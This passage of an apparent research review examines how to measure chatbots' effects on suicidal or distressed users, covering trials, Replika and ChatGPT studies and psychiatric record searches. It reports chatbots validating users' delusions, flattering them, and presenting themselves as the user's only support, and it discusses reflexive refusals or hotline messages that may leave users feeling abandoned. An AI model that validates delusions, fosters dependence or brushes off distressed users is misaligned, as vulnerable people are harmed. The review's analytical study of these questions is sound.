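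This is good evidence that a service can randomise help for suicidal people without turning anyone away. But it compares trained with untrained counsellors, so it doesn't show whether ringing a crisis line is better than not ringing. Callers who feel less suicidal at the end of a call may also not stay that way.

The trial was less precise than one with 1,507 independent calls, because calls to the same centre tend to resemble one another. The centres averaged about 89 calls each. If outcomes within a centre correlated at just 0.02, the 1,507 calls would provide as much information as about 550 independent calls (1,507 / (1 + 88 × 0.02)). A chatbot company that randomised whole countries would have the same problem on a larger scale. With 20 countries, adding another million users in each would barely improve precision.

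*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes a later trial that did count self-harm. Three US health systems found outpatients who had reported frequent thoughts of death or self-harm on the PHQ-9. A computer randomly assigned them to usual care, an offer of regular risk checks and help with follow-up care, or an offer of online training in coping skills. The researchers counted attempts and deaths over 18 months from medical records, insurance claims and death certificates.

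In *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022), a study of 18,882 patients, offering risk checks did not reduce self-harm, and offering skills training significantly increased it compared with usual care. Of the patients offered the training, 3.9% harmed themselves. The skills came from an established therapy for suicidal people and included mindfulness and slow breathing. Few clinicians would have expected them to do damage.

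According to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *UH3 Project*, the risk was highest among people who started a programme and stopped within three months. Stopping might have harmed them, or they might have stopped because they were already getting worse. The main result avoids this problem because the researchers compared the groups as assigned, including people who never answered the invitation.

### What a safety measure does to the user

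Giving a crisis-line number, refusing a request and ending a conversation are all interventions, and the effect of each depends on what would have happened without it. Each may protect someone, make no difference, or lead them to close the app and stay alone.

Suppose 10,000 people mention suicide and the chatbot shows them each a message with a helpline number. The message leads 300 of them to call, and their risk of an attempt falls from 10% to 5%, which prevents 15 attempts. Another 1,000 feel brushed off and stop talking to anyone, and their risk rises from 5% to 6.5%, which adds 15. The company would see 300 calls in its records, which would look like a success, although the message had no net effect on attempts.

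Evidence on referral comes from crisis lines and from the people chatbots send to them. *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline* (2025) cites an evaluation of the network's online chat service, in which two-thirds of suicidal users found the chat helpful and nearly half said they were less suicidal by the end. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures* reviewed nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which found that suicidal distress fell after calls. These results are encouraging, but before-and-after figures can't separate the effect of a call or chat from a crisis easing on its own. They also cover only people who made contact, and many people who see a crisis line's number never use it.

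In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, 89.1% of respondents said an AI had suggested professional or crisis support, and nearly all of those thought it should. But such suggestions had no clear association with contacting a professional (odds ratio 1.09, confidence interval 0.66 to 1.86), though a moderate effect in either direction is possible. Respondents who said an AI had suggested a friend, relative or peer had twice the odds of contacting a trusted person. Chatbots may make that suggestion more often to people who have mentioned a friend, so this result is a good reason to run a randomized test, but not to change every chatbot now.

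The same survey asked people to rank replies to someone who says they are thinking of killing themselves. Those who had not had suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred replies that gave crisis resources or handed the person over to a human to replies that continued the conversation. Among people with two or more signs of high risk, this preference almost disappeared. People's preferences affect whether they stay to read the next message, but don't establish which reply would keep them safe.

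Repeating a referral might help people or annoy them. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) found in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that all 17 chatbots they tested referred a scripted user to outside help. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped urging help after the user's first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was usually still urging it after the tenth. Only 2% of the replies that urged help asked what was stopping the user from getting it. Nepal and colleagues say nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be, which a live experiment could test.

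### Mandatory referral and liability

Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Supporters of firm rules think chatbots otherwise keep people talking when they should send them to a human. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients* (Frances, 2025), the psychologist Ursula Whiteside says chatbots should act "less like 'therapists' and more like bridges", push harder for human contact as distress rises, and have hard stops on anything that encourages harm. The test by Nepal and colleagues gives her worry some support. Chatbots that stopped recommending outside help sooner presented themselves more often as the user's source of support.

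Whiteside also recommends that chatbots teach quick calming skills, including paced breathing. She was one of the researchers on the outpatient trial in which an offer of online skills training increased self-harm. The trial doesn't show that her advice is wrong, because a tip during a crisis is quite different from a course offered by a health system, but it is a good reason to test the advice before a law requires it.

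Miers and Yeh argue the opposite in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*. They describe the California law as barring mental health conversations unless the provider has a protocol for suicidal thoughts, and they also criticise a New York bill that would keep chatbots out of discussions suited to licensed professionals. They argue that because providers can't prevent every suicide, companies that fear lawsuits will respond to any mention of distress by giving a hotline number or ending the conversation. Users would then lose help that some value highly. In one study of over 1,000 Replika users, 30 said the chatbot had helped them avoid suicide.

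Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* compares chatbot liability with early internet law. A US court ruling had made websites that moderated users' posts easier to sue than websites that didn't. Congress later protected the moderating websites through Section 230. The comparison is only partly convincing, because those websites hosted other people's words, while a chatbot's replies are written by the company's own product.

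Little direct evidence shows that refusals or hotline messages leave people worse off. Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, argue that an abrupt refusal can feel like abandonment, especially to someone who has been rejected before. They propose that a chatbot should explain its limits and help plan a next step before it stops. They base their argument on theories of psychotherapy and a few users' accounts, and present it as a hypothesis. One of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents was frustrated by repeated helpline messages, but a single account can't show how often this happens.

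Chatbots did not withdraw in the test by Nepal and colleagues either, nine months after the California law took effect. All but the three most persistent offered to keep talking in at least 82.5% of their replies after a refusal. In all five product lines with two versions, the newer version recommended outside help for fewer turns, rather than pushing hotlines harder. This is weak evidence against Miers and Yeh because the researchers used the programmers' interface rather than consumer apps, and the law covers companion chatbots. The scripted user also mentioned suicide outright, whereas Miers and Yeh are more worried about people who are merely sad.

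The rules also affect what researchers can learn. Where the law requires a referral, a company can't withhold it from a random group of users, though it can vary the wording or what comes next. Liability may also discourage testing, because an experiment that finds harm gives a family suing the company strong evidence. But a company fully protected from lawsuits would have less reason to find out whether its replies do harm.

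### What companies have published

OpenAI has published more than most companies about changes to crisis replies. The table gives its figures for suicide and self-harm.

| Published | What OpenAI compared | Reported change |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Replies in live traffic, against the August version of GPT-5 | 65% fewer undesired replies |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 and GPT-4o on difficult conversations, rated by clinicians | 52% fewer undesired replies |
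| October 2025 | New and previous GPT-5, scored automatically | Compliant replies rose from 77% to 91% |
| May 2026 | Long test conversations, with and without new safety updates | Safe replies improved by 50% |
| May 2026 | Test cases spread over several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | Safe replies improved by 39% |

The May 2026 figures come from OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which describes an update that lets ChatGPT use short notes about earlier signs of danger. OpenAI gives no starting rate, so a 50% improvement could mean that safe replies rose from 20% to 30%, or from 60% to 90%.

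All these figures describe the chatbot's replies, not what happened to the people who received them. OpenAI used its own guides to desirable behaviour both to train the model and to score it, so a better score shows that the training worked but doesn't show that the guides were right. Clinicians who rated the October 2025 replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The live-traffic estimate compares different periods, between which the mix of users and conversations may have changed.

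None of these publications reports whether users were less suicidal a week later, contacted anyone or attempted suicide. In the May 2026 tests, OpenAI found no meaningful difference in people's preference for ordinary replies written with or without the safety notes, which is useful for a product but doesn't measure safety.

OpenAI's reports on its alert systems also don't show whether the systems help people. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says families' engagement with parental controls has been encouraging, but engagement doesn't show that the controls help. The announcement of Trusted Contact gives a target of reviewing cases in under an hour but no results. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report of alerts not reaching parents in October.

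Platformer hoped that OpenAI would later publish whether its changes had reduced the number of users in trouble. That number could fall because people had recovered, learned to hide suicidal thoughts from ChatGPT, or moved to another chatbot, so a drop alone would not show that the changes had helped. A randomized comparison with a follow-up survey would at least follow the same people over time in each arm. OpenAI has the experience to do this because it worked with MIT on the trial that measured loneliness in 981 ChatGPT users.

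### Whether it is right to randomise people at risk

Simon and colleagues faced most of the ethical objections before their outpatient trial began. They randomised patients without asking them and never contacted those who stayed in usual care. People offered a programme learned about the study in the invitation and could decline. The researchers argued that a trial limited to people who volunteered for outreach would not show what happens when a health system offers it to everyone.

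US rules allow researchers to skip consent only when a study adds no more than minimal risk. Reviewers questioned how that could apply to people who might kill themselves. Simon and colleagues answered that the patients' existing danger was separate from any danger the study added, and that patients in usual care would get the same treatment they would have had without a study. The reviewers accepted this, but one of the programmes turned out to increase self-harm, which shows that a judgment of minimal risk can be wrong. However, a health system that had adopted the programme without a trial would have harmed its patients and probably never found out.

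Chatbot users have less reason than patients to expect that they are part of research. The health systems' privacy notices mentioned research, and the trial left out anyone who had asked not to take part. A company could ask for permission when people open an account, since a crisis is a bad time to read a consent form. It could also publish the results and let people leave the study at any time. Secret experiments could themselves do harm, because people who fear being studied may stop mentioning suicide.

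A chatbot company also has a stronger duty to intervene than researchers who work from records. Simon and colleagues expected to wait three months or more to learn of a suicide attempt, too late to intervene. A company receives a suicidal message within seconds, and it can't withhold help from that person to preserve a control group. Both groups should therefore get every emergency measure that experts agree on, and the trial should vary only what they disagree about, such as how to reply when someone refuses a referral. The groups will then differ less, so the trial needs more people to detect an effect.

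Stopping rules limit the harm if one version proves worse. Simon and colleagues planned to check for increased harm three times a year, starting 12 months after enrolment began, with the results hidden from most of the study's staff. They did not plan to stop early for benefit, because the outcome data would arrive too late for that to be useful. They did not judge whether the study had caused each suicide attempt, because they expected several hundred and only a comparison of rates could show an effect. Repeated checks need a stricter threshold, because monitors who tested the data five times at the usual 5% level would raise a false alarm in about 14% of trials of equally safe versions.

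Supporters of experiments reply that companies already make untested changes to everyone. Between consecutive versions of two OpenAI models, the number of refusals after which the chatbot still recommended help fell by about half, and no published study shows whether users fared better or worse. If that change was harmful, a trial that gave it to half the users would have spared the other half. This argument supports randomising replies on which experts disagree, but it is a poor reason to withhold help that nobody doubts. It is most persuasive for staged rollouts, where some people have to wait anyway and the company only has to choose them at random.

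## Comparing users with non-users, and periods before and after

People in a crisis are hard to recruit for an experiment, and companies control most of the chatbots these people use. So researchers often compare people who already talk to chatbots with people who don't, or follow the same people before and after they start. These comparisons are inexpensive and can cover thousands of people for years, but distress can easily confound the results, because it may both lead people to use chatbots and affect how they fare afterward.

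Suppose the chatbot has no effect on anyone, but 60% of heavy users and 10% of non-users are severely ill. Over the following year, 10% of severely ill people and 1% of everyone else reach a crisis.

| | 1,000 heavy users | 1,000 non-users |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 600, of whom 60 reach a crisis | 100, of whom 10 do |
| Others | 400, of whom 4 do | 900, of whom 9 do |
| All | 64 crises (6.4%) | 19 crises (1.9%) |

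Heavy users reach a crisis about 3.4 times as often as non-users. The difference disappears if researchers compare severely ill users with severely ill non-users, and the remaining users with the remaining non-users.

But researchers rarely know exactly who is severely ill. If their questionnaire correctly classifies 80% of people who are severely ill and 80% of people who aren't, then 8.7% of heavy users and 3.8% of non-users labeled severely ill reach a crisis. Among those labeled not severely ill, 3.5% of heavy users and 1.2% of non-users do. Researchers could truthfully say they had adjusted for severity, yet heavy users would still seem to have between 2.3 and 2.8 times the risk of non-users.

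### Matching people and comparing changes

A propensity score combines many differences between people into one number, the probability that someone with a given set of traits uses a chatbot. Researchers estimate it from information recorded before anyone started using one. They then group people with similar scores, compare users with non-users within each group, and average the results.

Matching users with non-users by score works only if nothing else affects both chatbot use and the outcome among people with the same score. A man whose wife has just left him may have the same age, diagnosis and questionnaire scores as his match, but the separation may both lead him to open the app and make his distress worse. His medical record won't mention the separation for weeks, if ever.

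Difference-in-differences compares the change in users' distress with the change in non-users' distress, instead of comparing their levels of distress. If average distress rises from 12 to 15 among people who start using a chatbot, and from 10 to 11 among similar people who don't, the estimated effect is (15 − 12) − (11 − 10) = 2 points. Anything about a person that stays constant, such as a difficult childhood, doesn't affect the estimate as long as its influence on distress stays constant too.

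The calculation relies on parallel trends, the assumption that users would have changed by the same amount as non-users if they had never used the chatbot. That is doubtful when people start using it because something in their lives is changing. If the users above would have reached 15 anyway, the true effect is zero. Researchers can check whether the two groups changed at similar rates beforehand, but this check can miss a sudden change, such as a breakup the day before someone first opens the app.

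### The Replika study

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, combined the two methods in a study of Reddit users. They collected 47,923 posts by 10,643 people in the main Replika forum between January 2023 and February 2025. The 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" counted as active users. They used each person's first post or comment in any of seven Replika forums as the start date, and gathered everything the person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

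The researchers compared these users with two other groups. One had 13,016 people from forums about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant. The other had 10,055 people from forums about films and cute animals. People in this second group had no start date, so the researchers gave each of them an artificial one, with a similar spread over the calendar.

The propensity score used people's activity on Reddit, their 500 most common words, other features of their language, and how often their posts showed signs of distress. After matching, 1,984 of the 3,451 Replika users remained. Software trained on posts from forums such as r/depression and r/SuicideWatch then labelled similar posts. The table gives the average change in each kind of language, in the paper's units.

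| Language about | Replika users | Voice-assistant users | Film and animal forum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.03 | −0.47 | −0.30 |
| Suicidal ideation | +0.12 | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| Depression | +0.08 | +0.18 | −0.04 |

Yuan and colleagues report that language about loneliness and suicidal ideation rose among Replika users relative to both comparison groups. Language about depression rose relative to both groups in the difference-in-differences analysis, but only relative to the film and animal forums in the matched comparison. The paper gives the relative rise in loneliness language as 106% in one calculation and 0.58% in another, so the standardised differences are a better measure of its size. For all three kinds of language, every standardised difference was small, at less than 0.2 standard deviations.

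Loneliness language hardly changed among the Replika users. More than nine-tenths of the gap comes from falls in the other two groups. If Replika users would otherwise have shared in those falls, Replika kept them lonelier than they would have been. But the matching could also have produced the falls through regression to the mean. Suppose film fans normally write 4 lonely posts in every 1,000 and Replika users write 10. To match a typical Replika user, researchers must pick a film fan who had an unusually lonely year. If one year's rate correlates with the next at 0.5, that film fan will fall back, on average, to 4 + 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 7, while the Replika user stays at 10. The comparison would then show a difference of 3 lonely posts per 1,000 even if Replika had no effect.

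The start dates are a bigger problem. Someone may use Replika for a year before posting about it, so the "before" year may be a year of use. People may also join a forum because something has gone wrong. One post paraphrased in the paper comes from someone who is losing friends, feels desperately lonely and asks whether Replika could help. If that was the person's first post in a Replika forum, it counts as loneliness after starting Replika, although the loneliness came first.

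On 3 February 2023, a month into the sampling period of Yuan and colleagues' study, Replika removed erotic role-play from its app. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, found that posts in Replika forums rose from about 93 a day to 374. For some of the users Yuan and colleagues studied, the "start" may therefore be the day they came to protest losing a feature they had used for years. Repeating the analysis without users whose start date falls in February or March 2023 would show how much this affects the results.

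Matching on a year's average can't separate people who are getting worse from people who are recovering. Yuan and colleagues checked for parallel trends, but only by looking at smoothed charts, which could hide a sharp decline in the last two weeks.

The outcome is also a label that software assigns to a post, not a diagnosis. The software was about 90% accurate in tests. If 10 of every 1,000 posts express suicidal thoughts, and the software is right 90% of the time about both kinds of post, it will flag 9 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990. A change in what people write about, such as more posts on breakups and fewer on football, could therefore look like a change in suicidal thinking.

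The paper describes its results differently in different places. The abstract mentions loneliness and suicidal ideation, the conclusion adds depression, and a caption in the appendix lists a further comparison group that the main analysis leaves out. Yuan and colleagues accept that the study cannot establish causation. They also interviewed 15 users of companion chatbots, whose accounts suggest both benefit and harm. One had used a chatbot to rehearse a conversation with a friend, while another no longer saw the need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." The study justifies investigating Replika further, but it doesn't show that Replika makes people lonelier or more suicidal.

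### Designing the analysis as if it were a trial

Many of these problems come from deciding too late who counts as a user and when use began. In target trial emulation, researchers write down the randomized trial they would run if they could, then copy each part of it as closely as their records allow.

| Part of the plan | Imagined trial | Copy made from records |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Adults newly diagnosed with depression who have never used a chatbot for support | The same kind of people, found through a clinic that asks every patient about chatbots |
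| Comparison | Start using a chatbot, or start an online self-help course | People who happened to start one or the other |
| Start of follow-up | The day of assignment | The day of first use |
| Outcome | Emergency visits for self-harm within a year | The same, from hospital records |
| Who counts as a user | Everyone assigned to the chatbot | Everyone who started, even if they stopped the next day |

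Comparing chatbot users with people starting a self-help course is useful because both groups have just gone looking for support, unlike film fans who are assigned an artificial start date.

Following the last row avoids a common error. Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot that causes crises in the first months of use. 40 of them reach a crisis in the first six months and 20 in the next six. Among 1,000 similar people who don't start, 20 reach a crisis in each half-year, so the chatbot has added 20 crises. But if researchers define a user as someone who used the chatbot for six months without a crisis, they will count 20 crises among 960 users (2.1%) and 40 among 1,000 non-users over the full year (4.0%), and the chatbot will seem to halve the risk. Statisticians call this immortal time bias, because people only count as users if they get through the first six months without a crisis.

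Good planning doesn't remove confounding by distress, because researchers still have to assume that they have measured every important reason why one person chose the chatbot and another chose the course. The method also needs a first day of use, but people who gradually begin talking to a chatbot about their troubles have no clear start date. Company logs could identify the first conversation about distress, but most health records contain nothing about chatbots.

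### Comparing a person with themselves

Researchers can also deal with differences between people by comparing each person with themselves at another time. In a case-crossover study, they check whether people who had a crisis used the chatbot more just before it than at some earlier time. Genes, upbringing and personality can't explain a difference in use, because they are the same at both times.

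In a hypothetical example, 100 people are admitted to hospital with psychosis. On the night before admission, 40 of them talked to a chatbot past two in the morning, and 15 did on the same weekday four weeks earlier. Ten did so on both nights, which leaves 30 who did so only on the night before admission and five who did so only on the earlier night. The comparison uses only these 35 people, because their behaviour differed between the two nights, and the estimated ratio is 30 / 5 = 6.

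The method assumes that nothing affecting both chatbot use and the risk of admission changed between the two nights. But people often stop sleeping as psychosis develops, which gives them more time to use a chatbot. Researchers could run the same comparison for an activity that probably doesn't cause psychosis, such as watching films. If late-night film watching showed a fivefold rise, most of the sixfold rise in chatbot use would probably reflect sleeplessness. Researchers should also look at the weeks before the first symptoms, because the illness is already well advanced by the night before admission.

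A self-controlled design suits a brief exposure with a quick effect, such as one bad conversation. It is much less useful for a belief that a chatbot has reinforced for six months, because there may be no recent unexposed period to compare with.

### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

None of these methods can rule out a cause that nobody measured, but researchers can calculate how strong it would have to be. If users have RR times the risk of non-users, the E-value is

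E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

A hidden cause could explain the whole association if it were E times as common among users as among non-users and also multiplied the risk by E. If either number were smaller than E, the other would have to be larger.

For the ratio of 3.37 in the first example, E is 6.2. Although that is high, severe illness was enough to explain the ratio, because it was 6 times as common among heavy users and multiplied the risk by 10. An E-value is therefore useful only alongside some idea of how strong the likely hidden causes are.

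The largest standardised difference for the three kinds of language in the Replika study was 0.19, which corresponds roughly to a ratio of 1.19 and an E-value of 1.7. This means a hidden cause could explain the difference if it were 1.7 times as common among Replika users as among their matches and made such language 1.7 times as likely. A recent breakup could easily do that, since people in severe distress are about twice as likely to turn to AI.

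A low E-value doesn't mean there is no effect. If a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users raised their risk of a crisis by 20%, it would harm a very large number of people, but that increase would be hard to distinguish from ordinary confounding in an observational study.

### Surveys and cohorts

One-time surveys often find that heavier chatbot users are lonelier or less happy. In one survey, cited by Yuan and colleagues, intensive use and frequent self-disclosure were associated with lower wellbeing, particularly among people with little offline support. A single survey can't show whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first, so a cohort study, which questions the same people again later, should be more informative.

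Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American adults who used Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. They asked about intensity of use, companionship, self-disclosure and wellbeing. They conclude that people who stayed more engaged with their companions had lower wellbeing, mainly because they spent less time with other people in person.

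The order of events is less clear than the paper's title suggests by saying that sustained companionship "predicts" lower wellbeing. How intensely people used chatbots at the first survey had no clear direct link with their wellbeing a year later (standardised coefficient −0.03, p = 0.51). There was a small indirect link, also −0.03, through how intensely they used chatbots at the second survey. But the researchers measured later use and later wellbeing at the same time, and they asked about time with other people only in the second survey.

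Causation could therefore run several ways. Chatbots may have taken up time that people would have spent with friends, or people who lost friends may have turned to chatbots. A move to a new city could also have separated people from their friends and led them to use chatbots more. The analysis adjusted for wellbeing at the first survey, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the heavier users had always been unhappier. But the model of later chatbot use left out earlier wellbeing, so it didn't test whether unhappy people went on to use chatbots more.

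The result might also be distorted by people who stopped using chatbots or left the cohort. Of the 439 who returned, 108 had stopped using chatbots. If people tend to stop once they feel better, those who continue will look worse off even if the chatbot has no effect. Most of the 743 people who did not return had left the survey website, perhaps for reasons unrelated to their mental health. But, as in the trials, some may have dropped out because they were getting worse.

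Half the participants had already used Character.AI for more than a year when the study began, and everyone had used it for at least a month, so the sample excluded anyone who had a bad first two weeks and deleted the app. The study also had no group of people who had never used a companion chatbot, so it compares more engaged users with less engaged ones.

The trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI partly tests these associations. If long hours with a chatbot made people lonely, those who spent the most time on it should have gained most from stopping. Zhao and colleagues found that the effect on loneliness did not depend on how much time people had reported spending with AI each day. Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the result may not apply to Character.AI, but it is some evidence against assuming that more hours of use cause more harm.

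### When a company changes or removes a chatbot

In a natural experiment, something outside people's control changes their access to a chatbot, ideally for reasons unrelated to how they feel. Replika's removal of erotic role-play came close to this. Italy's data protection authority had ordered Replika's maker to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content, and the company then removed the feature worldwide without warning.

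De Freitas and colleagues examined 12,793 posts from January and February 2023. The share that mentioned mental health problems rose from 0.13% (only 4 posts) before the removal to 0.65% afterwards. The number of posts also quadrupled, so different people may have been writing. Negative posts rose far more than at the same time in 2022 or after another Replika update, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely. Of 100 posts the researchers read for signs of mental health problems, 34 explicitly described them, and 32 of those blamed the removal. It seems fairly clear that the removal upset some people badly, but much less clear how many or for how long.

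In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) looked for a general pattern by collecting 30 cases in which a company had changed, restricted or closed a chatbot that people used for companionship. Companies made half of these changes for safety or legal compliance. For 19 cases, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after it. They used an interrupted time series, which projects the earlier trend forwards and measures how far later figures differ from it. They also used forums about films, mental health and Alexa to help account for events that affected everyone.

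Language expressing anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts became more common immediately after companies changed their companion chatbots. The increase in suicidal language was larger when a company removed or sharply restricted a way of relating to the companion than when it only changed the quality of the replies.

However, when a change left the companion accessible, Do and colleagues included it only if users had reacted badly to it in public, so the distress they found after such changes is partly a result of how they chose them. They left out updates that nobody minded or that helped people. Two weeks is also too short to distinguish temporary distress from lasting harm.

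The changes to ChatGPT look like a better opportunity because they affected so many people. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI switched the default model from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, then temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users after protests. OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 13 February 2026. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found posts about the August change that read like expressions of grief. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a comparison of Reddit posts in which the Replika change provoked more sadness and more language suggesting poor mental health than the switch to GPT-5 did.

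These posts can't show the effect on ChatGPT's users as a whole. In tests, GPT-4o encouraged delusions far more often than its successors did, so the switch may have helped some people who were losing touch with reality while causing grief to others who had lost a companion. The people who were grieving had a reason to post, but a man who slowly lost interest in his theory after his chatbot stopped confirming it probably wouldn't write to a forum about it. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) also points out that such posts are snapshots, so they don't show how anyone's grief developed.

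In August, almost everyone lost GPT-4o at once, so there was no obvious unaffected group. When it returned for paying users only, researchers could in principle have compared them with free users, though people who pay for a chatbot may be more attached to it. By February, most people still using GPT-4o had made an effort to keep it, and they knew it would be retired. Their distress may have started with the announcement, which would make the weeks just before the retirement a poor baseline.

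Chatbot outages last hours and usually come without warning, so they can help show immediate effects. Researchers could compare calls to a crisis line during outages with calls at the same hour in other weeks. If the line normally gets 300 calls in three hours, ten outages of that length would cover about 3,000 calls, enough to detect a rise of roughly 5% if calls vary only by chance. But some users would open another chatbot or wait, and outages may be more likely at busy times. More calls also wouldn't necessarily mean that the outage harmed people, because the extra callers could be people talking to a trained counsellor instead of a chatbot.

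### Losing a chatbot is not the reverse of having one

People may get worse when a chatbot disappears even if it had been harming them. Suppose a user, Nora, would have a distress score of 12 if she had never started using a companion chatbot. After a year with it, she scores 14 because she has stopped seeing her friends. The company then shuts it down, and two weeks later she scores 17. After six months, she has rebuilt some friendships and scores 12. The chatbot had raised her distress by 2 points, but a study that covered only the two weeks after the shutdown would find that losing it raised her distress by 3 points, and might conclude that it had been protecting her.

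How a company withdraws a chatbot also affects the result. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 companion app users to imagine an update. Those whose imagined companion turned cold rated their mourning at 50.6 out of 100, but at 39.0 if they could return to the old version. Do and colleagues judged that companies had given users adequate notice in only 10 of their 30 cases and practical help with the transition in 8. Some of the distress they measured may therefore reflect a badly handled withdrawal more than the absence of a chatbot.

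This helps explain why people who volunteered to give up AI for a limited time became less lonely in Zhao and colleagues' study, while suicidal language rose in forums whose members had lost an AI companion. A regulator deciding whether 13-year-olds may open new accounts needs to know the effect of never having a companion, and one deciding whether to close existing accounts also needs to know the effect of losing one.

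### An analysis with health outcomes

The studies of withdrawals described above measured what people wrote, not whether they needed medical care. Researchers could use Character.AI's age limit to study hospital visits. According to Do and colleagues, the company announced in October 2025 that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats by late November, after limiting them to two hours a day. People just over 18 kept their access, so they provide a comparison group.

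Researchers could count emergency visits for self-harm among people aged 16 to 17 and 18 to 19, in the three months before the limit and the three months after it. The estimated effect of the limit would be the change in the younger group minus the change in the older one. Data from earlier years would show whether visits in the two groups normally change by the same amount between autumn and winter. They may not, because many people leave home or start work at 18.

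Suppose there are a million people in each age group and about 1,000 visits in each group every three months. The estimate combines four counts of about 1,000, so its standard error from chance alone is √4,000, or about 63 visits. A change would have to be about 2.8 times that, or 177 visits, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If 5% of the younger group used the app regularly and had three times the ordinary risk, they would account for about 136 of the 1,000 visits. Even if losing the app doubled their risk, adding another 136 visits, the study would fail to detect the effect more than four times in ten.

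Including only people who had used the app would help a lot, because the other 95% add visits that the limit couldn't have affected. With 50,000 users in each age group, the smallest rise in their risk that the study could reliably detect would fall from about 130% to about 50%. Researchers would need the company's account records and permission to link them to hospital data. They would also have to account for teenagers who had lied about their age, some of whom would still have access and be counted in the comparison group.

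The comparison would measure how losing Character.AI affected teenagers who already used it, over one winter. To learn about teenagers who never start, researchers would have to follow later groups who turn 16 with the limit already in place. By then, other chatbots may have replaced Character.AI.

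## Counting cases in medical records and on platforms

Much of the public evidence that chatbots harm people consists of case counts. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that the New York Times found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. By April 2026, the Human Line Project had collected 376 self-reports of psychiatric emergencies, according to The Observer's *AI Psychosis: A Mental Health Crisis for the 21st Century*.

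Researchers can use counts like these to show that something happens, describe the people it happens to and decide what to study next. To infer anything about cause, they also need a denominator (how many people used chatbots), a comparison rate (how often similar people have the same crisis without using one) and an equal chance of detecting chatbot use in everyone.

Imagine a clinic where 90 patients got worse last year while using a chatbot. That is 90% of users if the clinic has 100 of them, but only 30% if it has 300. Suppose it has 300, and 210 of its 700 other patients also got worse. That is also 30%, so chatbot users fared no worse than the other patients. But if staff ask about chatbots mainly when a patient gets worse, the clinic's notes will still show a link between chatbot use and getting worse. Clinicians can create a false link between chatbots and psychosis in the same way,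 by questioning some patients more than others.

### The Danish records

Researchers at Aarhus University examined the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in the Central Denmark Region (Petrova, 2026, *AI and mental health*). They searched more than ten million notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT suggested. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read these and judged that chatbot use had had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. The most common was worsening delusions, in 11 patients. Another six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders.

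In the notes, the researchers also found 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and another 20 who had used them for practical tasks.

A psychiatrist has much more reason to write down that a chatbot told a patient he was being followed than that it explained a side effect, so these counts don't show that chatbots harm slightly more patients than they help. The notes must also miss most users, so 38 out of 126 is not the risk to a patient who uses a chatbot. In the Essen survey, 30% of psychiatric outpatients had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. The same share of the Danish patients would be about 16,000 people. Fewer of them were probably using chatbots early in the study, but 126 is still likely to be a tiny fraction of the true number.

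The number of notes describing potentially harmful use rose clearly over time. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the study, says that part of the increase is probably because the staff writing the notes had become more aware of chatbots. Greater awareness alone can produce a large increase. Suppose chatbots make 20 patients worse every year, and staff ask 5% of patients about chatbots in the first year, 20% in the second and 60% in the third. The notes will show 1 case, then 4, then 12.

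Østergaard also thinks the study found only "the tip of the iceberg", since staff in these hospitals don't routinely ask about chatbots. He is probably right that many harmful cases went unrecorded, but so did many helpful ones, and the notes don't show which group is larger. The university says the study does not document a direct causal relationship, but Østergaard argues that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. That is a sensible warning from a doctor, but its best support comes from transcripts and tests of how chatbots respond to delusions, not from the study's count of 38.

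### The Vanderbilt records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee started a similar search after noticing more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. They searched for AI-related words in the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care between 1 December 2022 and 15 April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and discarded incidental matches, which left 73 people.

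Two raters sorted the 73 cases into three groups. In 17 cases, the chatbot use was neutral, such as looking up recipes. In another 28, AI featured in a delusion but the notes recorded no chatbot use. In the remaining 28, chatbot use seemed to worsen the patient's psychosis, and the researchers classed these as AI psychosis.

| | Danish study | Vanderbilt study |
|---|---|---|
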